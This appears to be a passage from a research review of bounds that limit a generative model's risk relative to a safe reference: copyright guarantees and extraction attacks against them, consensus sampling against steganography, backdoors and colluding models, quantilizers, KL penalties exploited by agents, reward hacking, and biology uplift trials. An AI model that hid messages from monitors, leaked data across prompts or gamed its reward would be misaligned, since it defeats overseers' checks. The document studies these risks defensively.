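This guarantee limits KL divergence, which alone doesn't rule out a model that copies one time in ten. The algorithm is stricter than its theorem because it enforces the budget throughout every text it writes, so it can't make up for copying a few texts in full by staying close to the safe model in the rest. But the theorem doesn't translate this stricter rule into a limit on the probability of copying.

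The guarantee also weakens as the budget K grows. He and colleagues tested allowances from 0.1 to 20 per token on outputs of up to 200 tokens, so K ranged from 20 to 4,000. (They use natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits.) An allowance of 20 lets the method choose with certainty a token that the safe model gives a chance of one in 485 million. At that level the guarantee excludes almost nothing, so evidence for the method has to come from measurements.

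To measure copying, they prompted the models with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and scored the overlap with the real text in six ways. They then looked at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one. The table shows the best results at these settings for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported. Fluency is an AI judge's score out of 5 for continuations of the novels.

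The table includes four rival methods. MemFree blocks word sequences that appear on a list. RCAD makes the model less likely to continue as a retrieved copyrighted passage suggests. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from a small model. CP-Fuse is another method inspired by NAF.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
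| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| RCAD | 0.37 | 3.38 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse because it was designed for two models of similar ability trained on separate data. With five other pairs of models, Anchored Decoding scored between 0.48 and 0.56 for factuality and between 4.23 and 4.46 for fluency. It made Llama about 1.1 times slower.

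A large divergence between the models is only a rough sign of copying. It can also arise when the larger model has learned an obscure fact that the smaller one hasn't, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress such facts. They also note that openly licensed blogs and forums can contain famous passages from copyrighted books, so the safe model may reproduce them too.

### Models that satisfy the definition and still copy

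*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can be near access-free (NAF) and still let a user recover its training data word for word. In one proof, the user does this by combining answers to many prompts, which works because NAF limits each answer separately.

Suppose k = 10 and the safe model answers every prompt with ten random bits, so each possible answer has probability 2^-10. A second model treats the prompt as a position in its training data and returns the ten bits stored there. It gives that answer with probability 1, which is 2^10 times the safe model's probability, so its max-KL divergence from the safe model is exactly 10 bits. A user who asks for one position after another can retrieve a million bits of text with 100,000 prompts. No single answer breaks the bound, since ten bits are far too few to count as a copy.

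A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can return one bit per prompt and get it right about 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The user can then recover each bit by repeating the prompt many times and taking the more common answer.

Cohen's other proof uses only one prompt, and it applies to CP-Δ itself. Copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas, but not the ideas. Suppose a training algorithm builds an ordinary model and adds a lookup table that lists each training work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model prints the work; otherwise, it answers normally.

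A developer applies CP-Δ to this algorithm, and a user enters a description of a work that is in the first shard only. The steps are then as follows:

1. The first shard model finds the description in its table and prints the work with probability 1. It gives every other output a probability of 0.
2. The second shard model has no such entry. It answers normally, and gives the exact text of the work some tiny probability, say 2^-100.
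3. The lower of the two probabilities is 2^-100 for the work and 0 for everything else.
4. Dividing by Z, which is also 2^-100, raises the probability of the work to 1.

The user has received a verbatim copy without knowing a word of the original. The theorem about CP-Δ allows this because it gives a different k for each prompt. Here k is 100 bits, so the bound on the probability of copying is 2^100 × 2^-100 = 1, which rules nothing out. The models here share almost no probability outside the copied work, whereas those in the two-spike example shared half of theirs.

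Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that NAF may give useful protection in many natural settings. But real image models show some evidence of the same weakness. Cohen reports that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked models protected by a version of CP-k, using the captions of the target images as prompts. A single attempt produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, the rates were 8.52% for a single attempt and 77.36% for repeated attempts.

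Cohen regards this as good but not conclusive evidence. The attackers' prompts were only a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects, but the attackers had the target image and were trying to reproduce it, so they were hardly innocent users. Their version of CP-k also accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

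### Objections from copyright law

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that NAF misunderstands the law. In a passage that Cohen quotes, they write that a defendant who copied the plaintiff's work can't escape liability by showing that another source would have supplied the same material. Likewise, Alice can't excuse stealing Bob's golf clubs by pointing out that Eve was about to steal them.

Cohen agrees with Lee and colleagues that NAF doesn't work as a defence once copying has happened. If a model's output is similar to a work in its training data, the defendant had access to that work through the model, and a hypothetical safe model doesn't change that. NAF can reduce legal risk only by making similar outputs rare. Vyas and colleagues presented closeness to a safe model as a stronger guarantee than a lack of similarity, but they left open whether courts would accept it. Lee and colleagues'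 objection seems decisive against the defence, but it doesn't affect the bound on how often copying will happen.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran make a broader criticism of both NAF and differential privacy, an older guarantee for personal data. They argue that such rules are too strict in some ways, because the law lets people use ideas, facts, public-domain works and, under fair use, some protected expression. The rules are also too lenient if the same protected expression appears in many training items, because removing one item doesn't remove access to the work.

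Cohen accepts both points but denies that they make formal guarantees pointless, since nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. A guarantee that is too strict can still prevent infringement, though it also blocks some lawful outputs. Repeated expression is the more serious of the two problems because it makes a guarantee too lenient to prevent infringement, and Cohen's own proposal has to address it.

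### The same user in two worlds

The proposal takes its name from clean-room design, a practice in reverse engineering. A company that wants to make a compatible version of a rival's product gives its engineers a description of what the product does, but never the product itself. If the result resembles the original, the resemblance can't come from copying.

Cohen applies this to a person who uses a model. In the real world, the developer trains the model on a dataset D. In the clean room, the developer first removes a copyrighted work c and everything derived from it from D, then trains in the same way. The user has the same knowledge and the same strategy for writing prompts in both worlds. Cohen then compares the works that the user ends up with in each world, after any number of prompts.

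The definition has two parts:

- A user is β-blameless if, whichever copyrighted work the developer removes, the user's chance of producing something similar to it in the clean room is at most β. The same limit covers similarity to copyrighted works that the dataset never gave access to.
- A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying any copyrighted work in the real world.

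A user who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back will get it back even in the clean room, so that user isn't blameless and the definition doesn't protect them. But a children's author who owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham* can still be blameless if they take care not to imitate it.

This definition deals with both failures of NAF. It covers the user's whole interaction with the model, so a developer can't pass the test by leaking ten bits at a time. It also rules out the lookup table, because a user who describes a book's ideas gets the book itself in the real world but would probably get a new text in the clean room. More generally, Cohen calls a training algorithm "tainted" if one fixed strategy can extract works from any dataset given only a description of their ideas. A tainted algorithm can't be clean if there are enough sufficiently different ways to express the same ideas.

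The comparison still uses a safe model, since the clean-room model never had access to c. But the reference is now what a particular person would have produced with that model, rather than the model's answer to a single prompt.

### Differential privacy

Defining a clean algorithm doesn't show how to build one. Cohen proves that differential privacy is enough, if the dataset meets a strict condition.

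An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one item of data hardly changes its results. Let M be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one item. For every set S of possible trained models, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε controls how much one item can matter. One item can raise the probability of any result by up to about 11% when ε = 0.1, and by up to a factor of about 148 when ε = 5. The parameter δ lets the probability exceed this limit by a small amount. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training.

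The differential privacy inequality resembles the NAF bound but applies to the trained model, not just to its outputs. A model that stores its whole training set in its weights can still be NAF if it never outputs any of it, but it can't be differentially private. The differential privacy guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the model, so a user who sends it a million prompts learns no more about any one training item than the model itself reveals.

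The dataset must be "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. It may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Cleaning a work c out of a golden dataset removes at most one item, so the real dataset and the clean-room dataset differ by at most that item. Differential privacy covers this situation.

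The rest of the proof is addition. In the clean room, a β-blameless user produces something similar to c with probability at most β. In the real world, the probability is therefore at most e^ε × β + δ. If the dataset gives access to N copyrighted works, the total for all of them is at most N times this. Adding β for all other copyrighted works gives

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Cohen illustrates this with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. A person writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, while a famous novelist might want a risk of one in a billion. If δ is zero, β must be about 3 × 10^-9 for the toast and 3 × 10^-17 for the novel. (Cohen's figures of 10^-6 and 10^-15 seem to leave out the factor e^ε.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10^-6 or 10^-9. On that estimate, the person writing the toast could just about use the model, but the novelist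 would have to write without it.

The factor N probably overstates the risk. The proof adds up the risk for every work in the dataset, even though a realistic picture of a bird has practically no chance of resembling the Cat in the Hat. Counting only the works that share ideas with the user's project could tighten the bound a great deal, but would require further assumptions about what counts as similar.

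The demands on the data are harder to relax. Ordinary deduplication finds copies and near copies, but building a golden dataset also requires someone to judge whether two items derive from the same protected work. Buying licences isn't enough, because several licensed adaptations of one novel could together teach a model to reproduce it. Cohen thinks building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless". The guarantee would suit a developer who fine-tunes an existing model on a small collection, but it would cover only that collection.

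Differential privacy implies NAF for a suitable safe model, so a developer could use it to achieve NAF too. But it also reduces quality, and Chen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the loss is significant.

Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless, because that depends on what the same person would have produced with a model that doesn't exist. Cohen calls this the crux of the matter and admits having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, except that they seem to do so every day.

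Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule for who should pay when copying does occur, one that doesn't depend on the user's conduct. The developer pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides can establish this by examining the data.

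## Can such guarantees cover harms other than copying?

The guarantees against copying need a model that was not trained on the copied work, which a developer can get by deleting that work from the training data. No such deletion can guarantee that a model won't plant a security hole in the code it writes. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore start from several models and assume only that some of them are safe, without knowing which.

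The main concern is harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output. In steganography, for example, a model hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking text or picture, and some methods make the message provably undetectable to anyone without the key. Comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the output can still reveal it, because the model that hid the message gives that output a much higher probability than the other models do.

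### Consensus sampling

The algorithm takes k models, the number s of them that the user assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability of that output under each of the k models.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k values.
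4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose there are three models, and the user assumes that two are safe. If the models give an ordinary sentence probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the two lowest average 2.5% and all three average 3%, so the algorithm accepts the sentence 2.5/3, or about 83%, of the time. If one model gives a sentence with a hidden message a probability of 50%, while the other two each give it one in a billion, the algorithm accepts it about six times in a billion.

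Kalai and colleagues call the guarantee R-robustness. Let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and call a model's probability of producing something in U its risk. A sampler is R-robust if, for every possible U,

risk(sampler) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

Nobody has to say what is in U, and abstaining counts as safe.

The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of drawing a given output is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s lowest probabilities, which is at most the average for any s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all the outputs in U shows that one round's risk is at most the average risk of the s safest models, so the risk over R rounds is at most R times that. If the s safest models have an average risk of one in a million and R is 20, the sampler's risk is at most one in 50,000,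 even if an attacker controls all the other models.

The sampler abstains less often when the models overlap more. Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each output. Z is the chance that a round produces an answer, so the sampler abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. With Z = 0.2 and R = 20, that is 0.8^20, or about 1%.

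A sampler that kept going until it accepted something would have a risk of at most 1/Z times the average. With Z = 0.2, this is five times the average, a tighter bound than the twentyfold one. The limit on rounds matters when there is little overlap. If Z is one in a million, the 1/Z bound allows a risk of 100%, while stopping after 20 rounds keeps the risk below one in 50,000. However, the sampler then almost never answers.

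The copyright method CP-Δ never abstains, so the lookup table could make it reproduce a whole work. The models in that example had almost no overlap, so a consensus sampler would have abstained. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a factor lower than 1/Z.

### What agreement between models misses

If all the models produce unsafe outputs for some prompt, the sampler does too. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s of the models, while a prompt that gets past one model's safety training often works on others. Models also share ordinary mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families on standard benchmarks. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems,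 but only 76.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This result makes it harder to assume that separately built models fail independently, although it concerns wrong answers rather than sabotage.

The bound also applies to each prompt separately. Whatever the unsafe models do, their effect on one answer is equivalent to choosing one of R samples from the safe models or abstaining. An attacker can therefore convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, which is about 4.4 bits when R is 20. A 67-bit secret could still leak over 16 answers, and near access-freeness has the same weakness.

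The most serious practical problem is that even harmless models may overlap very little. Two models that punctuate differently may disagree slightly at every sentence, and over a long text these differences can multiply until almost no overlap is left. The problem is smaller for short answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula. Unsafe models can also reduce Z by giving low probabilities to ordinary answers. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Kalai and colleagues can guarantee only that Z is at least 0.1, so 20 rounds could end in abstention 12% of the time. Their guarantee about abstention applies only if a majority of the models are safe. One remedy they suggest is to have a small model write the answer using short hints from large models, because the small model is unlikely to be capable of hiding anything.

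In Kalai and colleagues' image experiment, two sources generated ordinary pictures and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts at any setting from R = 1 to R = 4, and its abstention rate fell from 37% to zero as R rose. But with only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. Both ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely. They present the experiment as a sanity check, and it doesn't show how well the method would work with models from different developers.

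A second experiment used strings of 64 random bits, with secrets of 1 to 16 bits hidden in them. The sampler suppressed long secrets much more than short ones. The theory predicts this, since a safe source produces any given one-bit secret about half the time by chance.

### Removing abstention

Cui, Fu and colleagues object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Their version, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an output. It records the outputs it rejects, and after R rejections it shortlists those that came closest to acceptance. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities assigned by the n models, then returns the output with the largest total.

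This adds a term to the bound:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the final choice is unsafe. Cui and colleagues assume that most of the models are safe and that their outputs overlap, and they treat the extra term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But with the numbers used above, (1 − Z)^R is about 0.012. Even if ρ were only 1%, the extra term would be about 1.2 × 10^-4, six times the original bound. With very little overlap, (1 − Z)^R stays close to 1 and ρ is practically the whole risk.

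In their tests, Cui and colleagues simulated unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of safe ones. They report a "safe rate", the share of all cases in which the answer came from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. The table adds the share of cases in which the answer came from an unsafe model, which is what remains after subtracting safe answers and abstentions.

| Method and setting | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
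|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, unsafe minority | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Reliable version, unsafe minority | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, colluding models | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Reliable version, colluding models | 68% | 32% | 0% |

Among the answers users received, the reliable version did better, especially when the unsafe models colluded. But because it answered every prompt, it gave about twice as many answers from unsafe models as the older method did. If one bad answer could be catastrophic, the older method may be preferable despite its abstentions.

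### Choosing from the best of what people do

The same kind of bound can apply to an agent, a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. The reference is then a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agent of this type, called a quantilizer, in 2015. It takes a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to perform each one, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, which is the top 1% if q is 0.01.

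The agent's utility function may leave out something that people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that simply maximises utility will choose such an action if it ranks highest, however rarely people would choose it. A quantilizer can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so for any cost that is never negative,

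expected cost(quantilizer) ≤ (1/q) × expected cost(base)

If people would cause a crash one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a crash at most one time in 10,000. It reaches this limit if all the actions that cause crashes are in its top 1%. In the terms of the copyright guarantee, the quantilizer stays within a max-KL divergence of log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, of the base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected utility.

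MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. If a harm requires one particular pair of actions, two separate choices with q = 0.01 can make that pair 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as under the reference model. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day would soon have no useful bound, unless it quantilized over whole plans instead of single actions.

The bound also assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. The blog post *when to use quantilization* points out that if they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. For example, if people's ordinary actions do great unseen harm and great unseen good that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer could multiply the harm while losing the good. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects more generally that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base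 model to the extent that it is more powerful. This seems right for any fixed base, since a smaller q both improves the choice of actions and weakens the bound.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

Chatbot developers use a related method in reinforcement learning, where a model produces different outputs and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Because the reward is only a rough measure of what the developers want, they usually also penalise KL divergence from a base model trained to predict human-written text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Michael Cohen (not the Cohen of the clean-room definition), Bengio and colleagues explain that this can fail because the base model only imitates the people whom the developers trust.

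Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitation, trained on limited data, gives pressing it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitation still predicts people very well, with a KL divergence of only 0.0014 bits. An agent that always presses the button diverges from the imitation by log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so a budget of 10 bits would allow it. But the agent's divergence from people is infinite, because it does something they never do.

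Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitation of people would not solve this problem. Their ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any such hypothesis, there is a second under which people act the same way until some event first happens and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second hypothesis needs a program only slightly longer, say by d bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^-d times that of the first.

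Both hypotheses make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data is evidence for one over the other. Once it happens, the agent can switch to maximising reward while adding a total of about d bits to its divergence from the reference model, however long it goes on acting. With more training data, fewer simple events are unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows extremely slowly.

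No real model is an ideal imitator, so a further experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the base model. The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation.

With a 20-nat budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once a conversation has gone silent, the base model also predicts more silence. With a 10-nat budget, the agent only partly learned to stay silent. An AI judge preferred the unmodified base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Silence was no less frequent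 in longer conversations with the same total budget.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of them. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can push an imitation into some simple, inhuman pattern. It does not test the theorem's other premise, that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple.

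Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about people gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human to decide. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so an agent within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of people. CP-Δ uses the minimum in the same way, but abstains where the imitator asks for help. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

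### Comparing with doing nothing

Another approach compares the effects of an agent's actions instead of the actions themselves. An agent told to carry a box across a room might break a vase on the way, because nothing in its reward mentions vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

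reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They consider three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

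In one test environment, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Suppose, for simplicity, that the penalty depends only on whether the vase ends up intact or broken.

| Baseline | Taking the vase off and leaving it off | Putting it back on the belt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (vase intact) | No penalty | Penalty once it breaks |
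| Inaction (vase broken) | Penalty at every step after it would have broken | Ends the penalty |
| Stepwise inaction | One penalty, when the agent takes it off | A second penalty |

With the inaction baseline, the best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues found that simulated agents did this under every version of the penalty that counted improvements as well as losses. Agents with the other two baselines left the vase safely on the floor.

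The starting state fails as a baseline in a different environment, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so under two of the three deviation measures tested, the agent took it off the belt to keep the world as it was. The inaction baselines avoid this because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

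Stepwise inaction did best overall, but it requires predicting what would happen later. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, so the method has to simulate the future both with and without that action. The method also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but they say such defaults are hard to define in general. The theories of harm that compare an action with a default have the same difficulty.

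### The guarantee is only as good as the reference

The methods that address other harms can only preserve whatever safety the reference already has. Like the copyright bound, consensus sampling and quantilizers limit risk only to a multiple of the reference's risk, so they help only if that risk is very small. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee even a fixed multiple, and the penalty for side effects ignores any damage already present in the baseline.

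*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for computer code. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, no method that uses only its verdicts can be guaranteed to make those answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer. This limit applies to penalties for moving away from a reference model, because they contain no information about which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues reduced the errors by also auditing some accepted answers for correctness.

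A safe reference can also be too weak to be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty for departing from the reference keeps an agent near the reference's level of performance, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward. In the experiments in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), when the best behaviour was far from the safe policy, often no intermediate penalty both stopped the exploitation and let the agent improve. A developer who wants a model to do much more than its reference therefore needs other evidence of safety.

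## How do experiments measure what a model adds?

Some of the evidence about misuse comes from experiments with people. Researchers measure uplift by giving two groups the same task and letting only one group use the model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing a study by its AI system, outcome, people tested and alternative instead of calling it an "uplift study", because that name presupposes that the model helps. The fuller description makes it harder to present a comparison with students using a search engine as a result about AI in general.

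### How the design affects the result

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which is allowed to use the model, or a control arm, which is not. If participants could choose, the most enthusiastic chatbot users would probably pick the treatment arm, and its results would partly reflect their enthusiasm.

In a small study, chance can still put most of the skilled people in one group. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses), therefore matched its 40 participants in pairs by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. *Helpful or Harmful* (2026), a study of software developers repairing security holes, uses a crossover design, in which each person works both with and without AI. This removes differences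 between people from the comparison, but what they learn in the first round can improve their results in the second.

Researchers must also choose which version of the model to test. Developers often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a released model refuse dangerous requests. The result shows what the model could add if someone got past its safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, instead gave biology novices a range of models with safeguards. Almost 90% of the novices with access did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards.

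In its 2025 trials, Anthropic chose the internet for the control arm because it was the most easily accessible alternative to a chatbot. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and who described control arms ranging from basic web search to help from human experts. Giving the control arm more resources reduces the measured uplift, so a developer can influence the result by choosing what the control arm may use.

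The choice of task can also hide uplift. In one of Zhang and colleagues' eight sets of tasks, everyone received the published paper explaining the central method. The control arm scored 0.58 on that set and the treatment arm scored 0.53, although the treatment arm did better on the other seven. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model would mainly have helped people find the paper. This explanation is uncertain because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

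The choice of scoring method matters most when few people finish the task. Counting only complete successes leaves out the progress of someone who failed at the last step, while giving partial credit may reward progress that would never lead to a working result. Graders can score the work without knowing who had access to the model, but participants always know whether they had it. Those who did may try harder because they expect the model to help, or may leave too much of the work to it.

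Finally, the result depends on elicitation, which is the effort put into drawing out the model's full ability. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that people who have never used generative AI might show little uplift, but could do much better after six months of learning. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with access to several models scored 0.25. A trial with unskilled users can therefore greatly understate what the model would add for skilled users.

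### The first trials

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a similar study that month. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large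 64% of the time. However, with 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

In 2025, Anthropic ran planning trials with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this trial but no trials by six other developers, evidently leaving out one that OpenAI ran in 2024.

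Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. This figure compares scores for written plans, so it doesn't mean 2.53 times as many people could have carried out a plan. As Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards but called them "precautionary and provisional".

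### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

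Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet but not AI tools, which the researchers blocked on participants' devices and on the network. The 77 in the treatment arm could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using such models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from.

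The primary outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 1.28 |

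The primary outcome did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.759). But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large fall in success or with more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished.

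The secondary outcomes suggest a modest benefit. None of the four later tasks showed a significant difference by itself, although growing cells came close (p = 0.059). The difference in that task was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone assigned to each arm, because attendance was determined after random assignment and the regular attenders in the two arms may have differed in other ways. The treatment arm also grew cells successfully about six days earlier.

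Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the treatment arm than in the control arm. Using a statistical model that pooled the results across tasks, they estimated the ratio for a typical task of this kind at 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that should contain the true value with 95% probability) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial produced too few successes, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome.

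Several things may have limited the benefit. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors. About 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image, though the models could interpret images. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

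People who used the models heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though people more skilled at using them might have gained more. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

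### Tests on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with many of the same models and found a much larger effect. The tasks were biosecurity questions and programming problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. On a test of practical virology, average scores rose from 0.05 to 0.28, higher than the 0.22 scored by experts who had the internet but no AI.

The most plausible reason for the different results is that Zhang and colleagues' participants only had to produce answers, and knowing the right answer about a procedure doesn't give someone the manual skill to carry it out. But the studies also differed in other ways. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Their many answers give precise averages for those ten people, but weaker evidence about novices in general.

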